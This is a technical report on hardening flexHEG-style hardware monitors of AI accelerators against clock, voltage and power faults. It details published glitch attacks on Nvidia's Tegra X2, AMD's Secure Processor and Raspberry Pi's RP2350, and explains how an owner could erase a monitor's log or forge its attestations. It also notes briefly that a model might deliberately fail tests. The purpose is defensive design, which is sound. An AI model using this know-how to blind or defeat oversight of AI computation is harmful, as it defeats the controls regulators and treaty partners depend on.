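# Protecting an always-on hardware monitor of AI computation from clock glitching, power collapse and voltage fault injection

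## What the monitor is and how clock and voltage faults arise

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does the bulk arithmetic of training and running AI models. Regulators, or rivals who sign an agreement about those models, may want proof of what a given accelerator has computed. One proposal is to add a monitor, a small trusted processor or circuit beside or inside the accelerator that can observe the computation and report on it or stop it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider family of "hardware-enabled mechanisms", which are policy functions built into AI hardware. The family also includes location checks and chips that run only under a licence.

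On-chip verification is a well-established idea in proposals for international AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight such proposals and finds on-chip verification in four and on-site human inspectors in seven.

The monitor sits in a machine that belongs to the party being monitored. That party controls the building, the power feed and the circuit board, so it may be able to interfere with the chip without cutting it open. Digital logic depends on a regular clock and a steady supply voltage, and if either strays far enough, the logic computes wrong answers or stops. Fault injection means deliberately disturbing a chip's physical conditions so that it computes wrongly.

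### The flexHEG design

The fullest public design for a monitor is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, the subject of three reports commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA and published in April 2025. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes putting each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with an auxiliary "guarantee processor", which is the monitor. It sits between the accelerator and the outside world, and can read the data and instructions passing in both directions, as well as encrypt and sign data. The chip's owner could therefore give an inspector a signed statement that, for instance, a training run stayed under some limit, while keeping the details of the run private.

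*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the companion report on engineering, describes where the monitor could be placed. A manufacturer could build it into the accelerator die, which gives the best access and makes its signals hardest to tamper with. A third party could retrofit it as a plug-in card or as a replacement for the network interface controller, the component that connects an accelerator to the other servers. For strong guarantees, Petrie and Aarne favour a design they call an interlock, in which all data and instructions must pass through the monitor to reach the accelerator.

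An accelerator soon runs out of data if a fault stops an interlock from forwarding it, but can keep running unmonitored if a fault stops a passive observer and no other circuit detects the failure.

The enclosure protects against drills and probes. One option is a conductive mesh in the wall whose electrical properties change when someone breaks it, with a separate tamper circuit that can erase keys or disable the accelerator. But the wall needs openings to let power in and heat out. Nvidia's B200 accelerator draws up to 1,200 watts and gives it off as heat, so whoever holds the machine has a legitimate electrical connection into the enclosure.

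Petrie and Aarne's design goals include protection against non-invasive attacks, because a method that works on one device may work on thousands. They want the monitor to withstand voltage glitching, which they note can defeat Secure Boot on an unprotected device. Secure Boot is a start-up check that lets a chip run only firmware carrying the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. An attacker swaps the firmware and disturbs the power supply during the check, so the chip accepts an invalid signature.

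An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), was more specific about the clock and power supply. It called for a real-time clock that resists clock-specific tampering and for protective mechanisms that do not rely on external power and could, for example, run on batteries.

### What the monitor could observe

Petrie and Aarne list five sources of information about a workload, none of which is good enough alone. Some of the weaknesses in the table below come from their report. The weaknesses of performance counters and power draw come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms.

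| Source | What it could show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | The model's parameters and other working data; snapshots for a later audit | A plug-in monitor reads memory through other components, and a skilled attacker may be able to falsify what they return |
| Instructions | Which operations the accelerator received | Informative only if the accelerator really executes what it receives |
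| Network traffic | How accelerators share one large job | Shows little of the work inside a single accelerator; the monitor must keep up with a very fast link |
| Performance counters | Counts of operations, memory accesses and link use | Firmware can reach today's counters, which chipmakers designed for debugging |
| Power draw | How hard the chip is working, and in what pattern | Hard to fake without physical changes, but cannot by itself separate AI training from, say, climate simulation |

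Combining sources helps because an attacker then has to falsify all of them consistently. The monitor could also recompute a random sample of the accelerator's results and compare the two. Petrie and Aarne would like a monitor that can double-check one of the 192 processing blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so it would need roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing capacity. Such a monitor would be much larger than the small security controllers that most anti-glitching work covers.

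The monitor stores readings from every source in its own registers and memory. A fault there can corrupt a correct measurement, so adding data sources does not help if the monitor's own arithmetic is wrong.

Observing a workload does not reveal what a model is "thinking". Petrie and Aarne hope to check properties such as how many accelerators are working together and how many floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of AI arithmetic) went into an output. More ambitious checks would establish whether training is under way, or how long a model's written chain of reasoning runs. These properties all describe the computation from outside. Full access to memory would give the monitor billions of numbers, but working out what aims or beliefs they encode is a separate research problem from protecting its clock and power supply. The monitor could confirm that a prescribed test of a model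 took place, but the score is only as informative as the test, and Petrie and colleagues call it "a very difficult open problem" to build tests that a model cannot deliberately fail.

### Whether any chip on sale contains one

No accelerator on sale in December 2026 appears to contain a monitor of this kind. This is an inference from published work, since chipmakers do not publish full lists of what their dies contain. In April 2026 Ansari graded on-chip metering of computation as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototypes. The 2024 memo had expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype, but it relies on external measurements of power. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed both the design of hardware-enabled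 mechanisms and their integration into computing infrastructure as frontiers for future work.

Nvidia, for its part, has opposed the enforcement half of the idea. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". (A monitor that only reports is neither, so the statement does not settle the matter.)

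Nvidia does deploy a tool called Fleet Intelligence that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, and Nvidia will make it mandatory for companies outside the United States that rent out GPU capacity. The Decoder described Nvidia's location check as customer-installed software that uses the GPU's existing security features and estimates position from network delays. An inspector cannot learn what a chip computes from its location.

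Some of the hardware a monitor needs is already on the die. Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations and memory accesses, and each Nvidia GPU reportedly has 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores that could in principle run new monitoring firmware. Purpose-built hardware would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a built-in monitor would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work.

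*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid depending on a trusted chip. It would place taps on the cables that enter and leave a data centre, arranged so that each side can check the other's equipment. The paper cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance about one chip's design and manufacture against a highly capable adversary. Taps at the boundary give a coarser view than a trusted chip would. They make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out of the data centre, but they do not directly prevent the computation.

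No such monitor has been deployed, so evidence about clock and voltage attacks has to come from other kinds of secure chip, where the physics is the same.

### Clock, supply, sleep and reset

A digital chip keeps its working values in registers, small storage cells that each hold a bit or a group of bits. Networks of transistors between the registers, called logic, compute new values from old ones. The clock is a signal that swings between low and high at a regular rate. At each rising edge, every register copies the value at its input and holds it until the next rising edge. Between edges, the logic's outputs may pass through wrong values, but this does no harm as long as the right value has arrived by the next edge.

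The time from one edge to the next is the clock period. A period of 5 nanoseconds (ns, billionths of a second) gives 200 million cycles a second. The monitor needs both this clock signal and a real-time clock, a counter that keeps track of the date and time. Under flexHEG, for example, an accelerator might have to stop if no fresh licence has arrived for three months. Someone who could slow the monitor's timekeeping would extend the three months without causing any calculation errors.

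Power reaches the logic through a supply rail, the conductor that carries a particular voltage across the chip. That voltage varies even without an attack. A chip that drew 1,200 watts at 0.8 volts would take 1,500 amperes, and when a load that large changes suddenly, the voltage dips briefly. Designers leave a margin for such dips.

Large chips have several power domains, parts whose supply the chip can switch separately from the rest, which makes sleep states possible. In a light sleep, the chip stops the clock to a domain but keeps the voltage up, so the registers keep their contents. In a deeper sleep, it either lowers the voltage to a level that preserves stored values but is too low for computing, or cuts the supply and loses the values. The always-on domain stays powered while the rest of the chip sleeps, so it is the natural place for a monitor. Despite its name, it still depends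 on external power and shuts off if someone unplugs the machine.

When power first arrives, registers contain arbitrary values. A reset signal forces them to a known starting state, and the chip should release that signal only once the supply and the clock are steady. Reset is a third input to the monitor that needs protection, because an attacker who can reset the monitor while leaving the accelerator running can erase whatever the monitor kept in ordinary registers.

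### The timing condition

Consider one path from a register, through some logic, to the next register. After a clock edge, the first register takes a moment to present its new value. The logic then needs time to compute. Finally, the value must stand still at the second register's input for a short interval before the next edge, the setup time, or the register may not capture it properly. The path works if

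register delay + logic delay + setup time ≤ clock period.

Every path on the chip must meet this condition in every cycle in which its result matters, so the slowest path limits the clock speed. If the value arrives late, the second register may keep its old value, take a mix of old and new bits, or hover for a while between 0 and 1. The chip then works with a wrong value that looks like any other. If that value is the outcome of a signature check, even a small fault can have serious consequences.

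An attacker can break the condition from either side. Clock glitching works on the right-hand side: the attacker alters the clock, typically by making one cycle too short for the logic to finish. Voltage fault injection works on the left. The attacker briefly moves the supply voltage out of range and lets it return, and while the voltage is low the transistors switch more slowly, so the delays grow. (Pushing the voltage up can cause faults too, because very fast logic may overwrite a value before the next register has finished capturing it.)

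How much do the delays grow? A standard approximation, the alpha-power law, is

delay ∝ V / (V − Vt)^a

where V is the supply voltage, Vt is the threshold voltage at which a transistor begins to conduct properly, and a is a constant that engineers fit to the manufacturing process. The important part is the difference V − Vt. As the supply approaches the threshold, that difference shrinks towards zero and the delay shoots up.

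Take a path that needs 4 ns in all at 0.8 V, with a 5 ns clock, a threshold of 0.35 V and a = 1.3. In normal operation there is 1 ns to spare. With the voltage untouched, the path fails in any cycle that the attacker cuts below 4 ns. With the clock untouched, it fails once its delay has grown by a quarter, from 4 ns to 5 ns. Putting the numbers into the formula gives these delays (for simplicity, all three parts of the delay scale together):

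| Supply voltage | Path delay | Fits a 5 ns cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 V | 4.00 ns | yes |
| 0.75 V | 4.37 ns | yes |
| 0.70 V | 4.85 ns | yes |
| 0.69 V | 4.97 ns | barely |
| 0.68 V | 5.09 ns | no |
| 0.60 V | 6.44 ns | no |
| 0.50 V | 10.4 ns | no |

A voltage sag of roughly 14 per cent, to about 0.69 V, uses up a timing margin of 20 per cent of the clock period.

The effects of the two disturbances also add up. The path tolerates a 4.2 ns cycle at 0.8 V or a 0.75 V supply with a 5 ns clock, but it fails when the short cycle and low voltage occur together, because it needs 4.37 ns at 0.75 V. A designer who tests the clock and the supply separately will overestimate the margin.

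A slower clock lets the circuit tolerate a much lower supply voltage. With a 20 ns period, the same path would still meet its timing at 0.45 V, where the formula gives a delay of about 16 ns, although the formula is only a rough guide so close to the threshold. A monitor that only counts events could run at this speed, but one that recomputes the accelerator's results probably could not.

In real chips, delay depends on temperature and varies from one chip to the next. A voltage dip shorter than a clock cycle slows the path only while it lasts, so it must be deeper to cause the same fault. The slowest path may also be idle in the cycle the attacker disturbs, and then no fault occurs.

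### What happens as the voltage falls

Below 0.69 V, the example chip starts to produce wrong results. The clock still runs, instructions still execute in sequence, and most of the shorter paths still work, so the monitor may look healthy from outside. Voltage fault injection exploits this range. The attacker wants the monitor to keep running but produce a wrong result, such as classifying a forbidden workload as permitted.

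At still lower voltages, the logic stops working but the stored data survives. A typical memory cell consists of two small circuits that each maintain the other's state, and holding a state takes less voltage than switching on time. The lowest supply voltage at which memory cells and registers keep their contents is called the data retention voltage. Between that voltage and the minimum at which the logic can run, a chip can stop running with its memory intact, and it may be able to resume if the voltage returns. A monitor in this state can't observe the accelerator. Whether the accelerator keeps working in the meantime depends on whether it has a separate supply and whether anything reacts when the monitor stops signaling.

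Memory cells lose their contents when the supply falls below their data retention voltage. No two cells are exactly alike, so they lose data over a range of voltages, and this range differs from chip to chip. When power returns, the cells hold arbitrary values and the monitor has to restart from reset.

A power collapse is a sustained supply drop that stops logic instead of making it miscalculate. In practice, it overlaps with voltage fault injection, because the supply passes through the voltage range that produces wrong results both as it falls and as it recovers. Unless a circuit stops the clock or asserts reset in time, the monitor may compute wrong results during both transitions and write them to memory that survives the collapse.

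An attacker can gain as much by erasing the monitor's data as by corrupting it. Petrie and Aarne sketch a scheme in which each interlock keeps a running log of the operations that went into a model and attaches the log to any data it sends to other accelerators. Because the log starts at zero when the machine powers up, they require a power cycle at the start, with the accelerator off long enough to clear its memory. If the monitor's supply collapses but the accelerator's does not, the log is lost while the half-trained model stays in the accelerator's memory. A monitor that simply restarts will then begin a new log at zero that omits the earlier training.

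## Which attackers to design for, and what glitching has done to secure chips

Erasing a monitor's log takes skill and equipment, and whether anyone would try depends on what they stand to gain. A designer has to decide which attacker to design against before choosing any circuits, because a monitor that deters a cautious company may be useless against a government that has just abandoned a treaty.

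### Choosing the attacker

The attacker may own the machine or only rent time on it. A remote customer has no physical access to the power supply or the clock, although some processors have let software change the processor's voltage. The owner controls the whole machine and can repeat an attack as often as necessary. In practice, maintenance staff and system administrators have much the same access as the owner.

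Attackers also differ in how much they fear discovery. Petrie and Aarne call an attacker covert if it would cheat only when it expected to get away with it, and overt if it would cheat in plain view. Against a covert attacker, it is enough that tampering leaves marks for an inspector to find. An overt attacker does not care about marks, so the device itself has to react and disable the accelerator before the attacker gets past the monitor. Petrie and Aarne work through four uses of a monitor, each with a different opponent:

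| Use of the monitor | Attacker | Likely resources | Devices the attacker must break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | A company that fears discovery | A few trusted employees | A small number, which it could report as lost |
| Checking a treaty | A state that fears discovery | Perhaps hundreds of specialists | Few enough to escape random inspection |
| Enforcing a treaty | A state that may break it openly | Perhaps thousands of experts | Thousands or millions |
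| Protecting model weights | Outsiders or a rogue employee | Varies | One |

The staff numbers are guesses, but they rest on the sound reasoning that every extra participant is a potential whistleblower. Volkswagen's emissions fraud, cited as an example of corporate cheating, involved dozens of employees. A state has a further advantage if it helps design or manufacture the monitor, because it can plant a weakness that looks like an honest mistake.

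The attacker's goal matters as much as the attacker's identity. An attacker who wants to forge reports can make the monitor sign a false statement, or steal its signing key and sign statements elsewhere. A stolen key keeps working without further access to the hardware. Silencing the monitor takes more work, because the attacker has to do it on every accelerator in the forbidden job and then explain the missing reports. An overt attacker doesn't need to explain anything and just wants the accelerators to run without their monitors, which a monitor that can only report cannot prevent.

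Petrie and Aarne also worry that a rival state could use the monitor for sabotage, by disabling someone else's accelerators. Any circuit that shuts down an accelerator when it senses a disturbance gives an attacker a new way to cause a shutdown.

### Why the cost per device matters

An attack on many devices has a one-off cost, the research needed to find a method that works, and a cost that recurs with each device:

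total cost = research cost + number of devices × cost per device.

Suppose the research costs $5 million, and one method takes $500 of labour per device while another takes $20,000. For a single device, the total costs are almost the same. For 10,000 accelerators, they are $10 million and $205 million, or $1,000 and $20,500 per accelerator. An AI accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so the cheaper method adds little to the price of the hardware, while the more expensive one nearly doubles it.

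A company that can afford a data centre can easily afford even the most expensive fault-injection equipment. *SoK*, a survey of fault injection by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), puts the price of a clock or voltage glitching set-up at $50 to $600. Equipment for electromagnetic fault injection, which uses a pulse from a small coil held close to the chip, costs $4,000 to more than $10,000, and laser equipment costs $500 to more than $50,000. These are rough estimates from retail prices and individual experiments. The need for skilled labour, the loss of ruined chips and the risk of discovery are greater deterrents than the price of equipment.

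That risk grows quickly with the number of machines altered. If inspectors open 100 accelerators at random from a fleet of 10,000, and always recognise tampering in the ones they open, an owner who has altered 10 machines escapes detection about 90 per cent of the time. The chance of escape falls to 36 per cent with 100 altered machines, and to about 1 in 40,000 with 1,000.

Petrie and Aarne therefore ask for a monitor that would, in most circumstances, cost most actors more to defeat than they would gain, rather than one that nobody can break. A designer should assume that somebody will break one monitor, and focus on making the attack hard to repeat and of little use elsewhere. Model weights are the exception, because a thief needs only one copy.

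The published attacks on other secure chips give some idea of how expensive repetition is.

### Nvidia's Tegra X2

The Tegra X2, which Nvidia introduced in 2016, is the chip in this record that most resembles an AI accelerator. It combines general-purpose cores, a GPU and several small service processors on one die. Tesla used it in its Autopilot system and Mercedes-Benz in its dashboards. One of the service processors starts before everything else and runs code from read-only memory. This processor is the chip's root of trust, which means the security of the rest of the chip depends on its keys and checks.

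*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) describes an attack on this processor. Nvidia had left a test bootloader in the read-only memory for its own use in the factory. The bootloader accepts a program over a serial connection, verifies only a simple checksum and runs the program with the highest privileges. In chips that Nvidia sells, fuses (bits that a manufacturer sets permanently) make the start-up code skip this bootloader. The start-up code checks two fuse settings, and it enters the test bootloader if it takes the wrong path at either of two branches. A brief drop in the supply voltage was enough to cause such an error.

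The researchers' equipment searched for about eight hours before the first successes. Nearly all the effort went into the research, because once they knew where to aim, they could open the bootloader within ten seconds, and usually within two.

Their program then copied out the entire start-up code, along with keys that decrypt later boot stages. Nvidia sets those keys during production, and nobody can change them afterwards. The attack's effect ends when the machine restarts, but a small implant on the board could repeat the attack at each start. A commercial implant for the Nintendo Switch, which used the earlier Tegra X1, had already shown that this was practical.

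Nvidia reproduced the attack, confirmed that it affected the X2 and earlier chips, and said that all its newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures. For chips already in use, it suggested board-level obstacles such as resistant epoxy, metal shielding and capacitors buried inside the circuit board. These slow each attack, but someone who wants to break only one chip could move it to their own board. Nvidia evidently knew about better defences, because leaked start-up code for a revised version of the X1 contained most of the standard software countermeasures, while the X2's code did not.

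### AMD's Secure Processor

AMD's Epyc server chips contain a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, whose role is much like a monitor's. It holds keys that the main cores cannot read and signs statements about the machine for remote users. AMD uses it for Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which encrypts the memory of each virtual machine that a cloud customer rents. The customer can request an attestation report, a signed statement about which software started and on which chip. AMD had said that SEV would protect a customer's data from a malicious administrator at the cloud company.

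In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) carried out an attack that such an administrator could make. When an Epyc chip starts, read-only code in the Secure Processor loads a public key from a flash memory chip on the motherboard. It computes the key's hash, a short digital fingerprint, and compares it with a stored value. If they match, the processor uses the key to check all the firmware that follows. The researchers put their own key in the flash memory and disturbed the voltage during the comparison, and the processor accepted the key. Every later signature check worked as AMD intended but relied on the researchers' key, so their firmware passed.

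The motherboard made this easier because the Secure Processor gets its power from an external voltage regulator, which accepts commands on exposed wires without checking who sent them. An observer could also tell from traffic to the flash memory when the check was taking place and whether it had passed. Buhren and colleagues doubt that authenticating the commands would help, because an attacker could replace the regulator.

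They compromised a chip from each of the three generations that supported SEV at the time. After tuning, between 0.13 and 0.20 per cent of attempts succeeded. Each failure required only a reset and took about three seconds, so the average wait for a success was 13.5 minutes on the oldest generation (Zen 1) and 46.5 minutes on the newest (Zen 3). The equipment cost about $42 and was small enough to stay inside the server.

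Preparing the Zen 3 machine took just under four hours. At that rate, 10,000 machines would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of work for one person. A company with five trusted employees would need four years, by which time the chips might be obsolete. A state with 240 technicians could finish in a month, and sooner if they got faster with practice.

An attacker who only wants to forge reports can avoid most of that work. Buhren and colleagues extracted the keys that the chips use to sign attestation reports. With one chip's key, an attacker can impersonate a genuine AMD machine to customers whose servers the attacker can't reach. Similarly, an attacker who broke one AI accelerator's monitor, perhaps bought second-hand, could use its key to forge reports for any number of machines. An inspector could limit the damage by keeping a register of every monitor's key, rejecting reports signed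 with any other key, and cancelling the key of any accelerator that its owner reports lost.

In the newest version of SEV, AMD tried to limit the use of stolen keys by making a chip's signing key depend on the version numbers of its firmware. For each firmware component, the chip takes a secret value and applies a one-way hash function 255 − v times, where v is the version number. Someone who has the result for one version can keep hashing to get the results for older versions, but cannot compute those for newer ones. A key stolen through a firmware bug would therefore become useless once AMD fixed the bug and customers insisted on the new version. But the chip reads v from a label on the firmware. The researchers' firmware carried the label 255, so the chip released secrets that let them compute a valid key for every version.

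Buhren and colleagues propose using a hash of the firmware in place of the version number. An attacker's firmware would then receive secrets specific to that firmware, and verifiers would reject reports signed with them. But every harmless update would also change the key, and a machine could no longer go back to an older version. A monitor with a short start-up program that seldom changes could probably tolerate these drawbacks.

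AMD questioned how practical the attack was, and the researchers disputed the obstacles AMD named, according to Windows Central's *AMD and researchers spar over shocking attack's real-world dangers*. The times and prices in the paper support the researchers' view when the attacker owns the machine, but an outsider would first have to get into the data centre.

Even a monitor with a perfectly protected power supply could have a flaw that attackers can exploit without glitching. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* covers a 2026 attack that exploits how AMD servers set up memory routing at startup. It too forges attestation reports, but it works every time and needs no physical access.

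### Raspberry Pi's RP2350

Neither of the 2021 papers describes a glitch detector that the attackers had to evade. Raspberry Pi's RP2350, a microcontroller (a small self-contained computer on a chip) that sells for about a dollar, is a harder target. CCC's *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches* describes it as one of the first generally available microcontrollers with active defences against fault injection. It has four glitch detectors, which can reset the chip when they sense a disturbance, and a coprocessor that checks the program's steps and inserts random delays. Two security firms tested these protections for months before the chip launched in August 2024.

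Raspberry Pi then offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory, which holds keys and security settings. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), contestants had a test board with easy access to the power supply and the clock. Nobody claimed the prize within the first month, so the company doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of the year. In January 2025, Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four winning attacks and a fifth from Hextree, a firm the company had hired to evaluate the chip, and all five require physical access.

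*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the attackers' joint account, explains how some of the faults got past the detectors. The last column below refers to the revised silicon that Raspberry Pi released in July 2025.

| Attack | What failed | Why the detectors did not stop it | Fixed in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply drop on the one-time memory | The chip took a test word for its security settings | They do not monitor that supply | Yes |
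| Voltage glitch on the USB bootloader | A routine trusted a restart option that it should have rechecked | Their calibration assumed a faster clock | Yes |
| Laser pulse | The chip checked the signature of one program and ran another | The fault affects only a tiny area | Yes |
| Electromagnetic pulses | Two corrupted instructions left part of the memory unlocked | They sense only at certain places on the chip | Yes |
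| Reading the memory with an ion beam | The stored bits were physically visible | There is no fault to detect | No |

The attack on the one-time memory exploited a check meant to catch power faults. The chip reads a known word next to each important setting, and if that word comes back wrong, it treats the setting as unreliable. But the memory has its own supply pin, and when that supply fails, the memory can keep returning whatever it last read correctly. If that is the known word, the check passes and the chip loads the same word as its security configuration, which switches debugging on. The same fault would have been far less useful to an attacker if that pattern of bits had meant "lock everything".

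Raspberry Pi had hardened the USB bootloader code that receives a restart command, but the function that carries out the command did not check its inputs. The compiler had arranged that function's instructions so that skipping either of two would select a dangerous kind of restart, in which the chip ran whatever program the attacker had left in memory without checking its signature. Marius Muench, one of the winners, found this attack after several months and many dead ends.

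The laser attack is also relevant to AMD's problem. It made the chip hash a properly signed program while the attacker's unsigned program waited to run. An attacker who could cause the same fault while the chip was hashing its firmware would defeat signing keys derived from that hash.

IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures Part 1* (2025) tested how well the detectors catch glitches. The company, which also carried out the ion-beam attack, ran a simple counting program on the chip and glitched the processor core's supply. An attempt succeeded if the count came out wrong and no detector triggered. With the detectors at their lowest setting, the best success rate was almost 14 per cent. The next setting made no difference, but the rate fell to nearly 7 per cent at the third and about one in 625,000 at the highest.

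That is a nearly 90,000-fold improvement, but IOActive could make 30 attempts a second, so a success still took less than six hours on average. The conditions were ideal, since the test program executed the vulnerable instruction almost continuously. IOActive thinks a real attack of this type, against software with its own countermeasures, might take several months.

A designer can control the time between attempts. At three seconds per attempt, as in the AMD attack, 625,000 attempts would take about 23 days. A monitor that waited a minute before restarting after an unexplained reset would stretch that to 434 days per success. The delay would inconvenience an honest owner very little if unexplained resets were rare.

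The five attacks also differ in how well they scale. According to Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *USENIX WOOT'25 Artifact Appendix*, the attack on the one-time memory's supply and the laser attack need irreversible changes to the chip, which an inspector might find. The voltage attack on the bootloader and the electromagnetic attack do not. Reading the memory with an ion beam is slow and expensive, so it makes sense for stealing one valuable key but very little sense for attacking a fleet. If, for illustration, the equipment cost $500 an hour and each chip took three eight-hour days, one chip would cost $12,000, and 10,000 chips would cost $120 million and occupy the equipment for 30,000 days.

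Raspberry Pi paid the full prize for each of the four winning attacks. It also admitted that it had overestimated its glitch detectors, the difficulty of injecting several faults in a row, and the cost of a laser attack. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* describes the revised chip, in which changes to the wiring layers corrected the start-up code and the circuits around the one-time memory. The company stopped making the original version and withdrew the remaining stock from sale. It had already sold more than half a million boards built around the RP2350, and the wiring changes cannot be applied to those chips.

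### Weaknesses that recur

All the fault attacks on these three chips took place during start-up, before normal operation began. Start-up is a good target because the chip repeats the same steps each time and a single decision determines whose software will run. The attacker can also try as many times as they like. The AMD chip took no countermeasures even after more than 1,100 failed starts an hour.

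Suppose the chip had locked itself permanently after ten failed starts. At a success rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have had a 1.3 per cent chance with each chip, and would have ruined about 77 chips for each one broken. An attacker who wanted a single signing key might accept that loss, but one who wanted to free a whole fleet from its monitors would destroy nearly all of it. The research would also cost more, since the first success on an AMD chip took up to six hours, or about 6,600 attempts. The counter that records failed starts has to survive resets and power loss, and attackers will try to glitch it too. Machines that aren't under attack also fail to start occasionally, so a real limit would need to be higher than ten.

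Attackers often got in through functions meant for the manufacturer or for repairs. The attack on the X2 used its test bootloader, two of the RP2350 attacks used the USB bootloader, and a third reopened the debugging port. Each function was still on the chip, and only a setting or a check blocked access to it. The safest course is to leave such functions out of the chips that go to customers, but this can also remove useful features. For example, one of Raspberry Pi's interim remedies disabled the USB bootloader, which also prevented firmware updates over USB.

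Every voltage attack here also required access to a supply connection near the chip. None worked through the building's mains supply. If a monitor's enclosure contains its voltage regulators as well as the chip, these attackers would have to open it first, so tamper evidence and tamper response would help. Reset pins need the same protection. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* describes how attackers bypassed a signature check on Microsoft's Xbox 360 with a reset pulse too short to reset the processor completely. Moving the regulators onto the chip would remove the exposed supply wires, but an electromagnetic pulse could still cause faults without contact with the supply.

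The RP2350's detectors worked well under the conditions Raspberry Pi had calibrated them for. They failed on a supply they did not monitor, at an unexpected clock speed and in parts of the chip where they had no sensor. A designer can list every supply, clock speed and operating mode of the monitor, including those it uses for only a few milliseconds during start-up, and check the detectors against each one.

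None of these cases involved clock glitching. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which clock and voltage glitches produced identical faults, as expected if both work by violating the timing condition. The lessons about start-up checks should therefore also apply to clock glitching, though the success rates may differ.

### What the published record leaves out

We can't tell from these cases how often glitching works on secure chips, because researchers publish the attacks that succeed. A team that spends six months on a chip without breaking it usually has nothing to present, so nobody counts that chip as having resisted attack. We know about Muench's months of failed attempts only because the last one worked. Published success rates are also biased upward, because researchers tend to report them for the settings that worked best.

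Some successes go unpublished too. A government that can break a widely used chip has good reason to keep that secret, and so does a business that sells implants for game consoles. Most chipmakers also prefer not to discuss their vulnerabilities, as Raspberry Pi has remarked. It is hard to say whether more successes or failures go unpublished.

The RP2350 contest is better evidence than the other two cases because Raspberry Pi announced it before anyone knew the outcome. After one month it would have looked like a success for the defence, but by the end of the year there were five working attacks. The contestants had a convenient test board, which a real attacker would have to build, but a state could pay for far more effort than a $20,000 prize attracts.

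A later Raspberry Pi contest is a rare public record of attackers failing. In July 2025 the company offered another $20,000 for a practical way to extract keys from the RP2350's encryption software by measuring side effects such as power consumption, without causing faults. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reports that there was still no winner almost six months later, and that the company removed one of the software's main defences to make the contest easier.

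## Giving the monitor its own supply, clock and reset through sleep

The voltage attacks on the Tegra X2, AMD's Secure Processor and the RP2350 all went through a supply connection close to the chip. The designer therefore has to decide early where the monitor's power, clock and reset signals come from, and what happens to each while the rest of the chip sleeps.

Earl Grey is a root-of-trust chip, now in production, from OpenTitan, an open-source project hosted by lowRISC. It is a good example because anyone can read its design files and because a small part of the chip stays in control while everything else is off, as a monitor would have to do. Earl Grey was not designed to monitor an accelerator, and its 32-bit processor is far too small to recompute an accelerator's results.

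### Two core supplies and four clocks

Earl Grey takes its main power from an external supply called VCC, and regulators on the chip derive two core supplies from it. According to OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification*, VCMAIN feeds the processor, the cryptographic blocks and almost all the memory, while VCAON feeds the always-on domain. The chip can switch VCMAIN off, but VCAON stays on as long as VCC does.

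Three more external supplies feed the analogue circuits and two groups of pins. The chip keeps running if one of the pin supplies fails, but the pins it feeds stop working. In a monitor built this way, an attacker could cut off reports, or a stop signal, without disturbing the processor.

The Analog Sensor Top (AST) contains the regulators, clock generators and sensors that detect physical attacks. OpenTitan's *Interface Signals* lists the clocks it produces: a main clock of up to 100 MHz, a 96 MHz clock for peripherals, a 48 MHz clock for USB and a 200 kHz clock for the always-on domain. One cycle of the 200 kHz clock lasts 5 microseconds (µs), or up to 500 cycles of the main clock.

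Because Earl Grey generates its own clocks, an attacker normally has no clock pin to glitch. But the chip does have an input for an external clock, which manufacturers need to calibrate the internal clocks and to program a new chip for the first time. One override signal makes that input the source of all four clocks, including the always-on clock. If an attacker could assert this signal on a finished product, the on-chip generators would offer no protection.

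The always-on domain is small. An earlier snapshot of the design, lowRISC's *TOP Earlgrey configuration*, puts the power, clock and reset managers there, along with a timer, the sensor controller, the pin controls and 4 kilobytes of memory. The processor and the alert handler, which selects the response to an alarm, are in the main domain.

### Into sleep and out again

The power manager switches Earl Grey's supplies and clocks. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for this block describes its two state machines, which are circuits that step through a fixed set of states. The slow machine runs on the 200 kHz clock, so it can control the main supply and the faster clocks while they are off. The fast machine runs at 24 MHz and handles the rest of the sequence, including most of the resets.

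The chip enters its deepest sleep in these steps:

1. Software sets a "low-power hint" and executes an instruction that halts the processor until an interrupt arrives. The halt alone does not start the sequence.
2. The fast machine stops the clocks to the individual blocks.
3. It cancels the sleep if an interrupt has just arrived, or if the chip is still writing to permanent memory.
4. It puts the blocks into reset and hands over to the slow machine.
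5. The slow machine stops the fast clocks at their source, isolates the main domain and switches off its supply.
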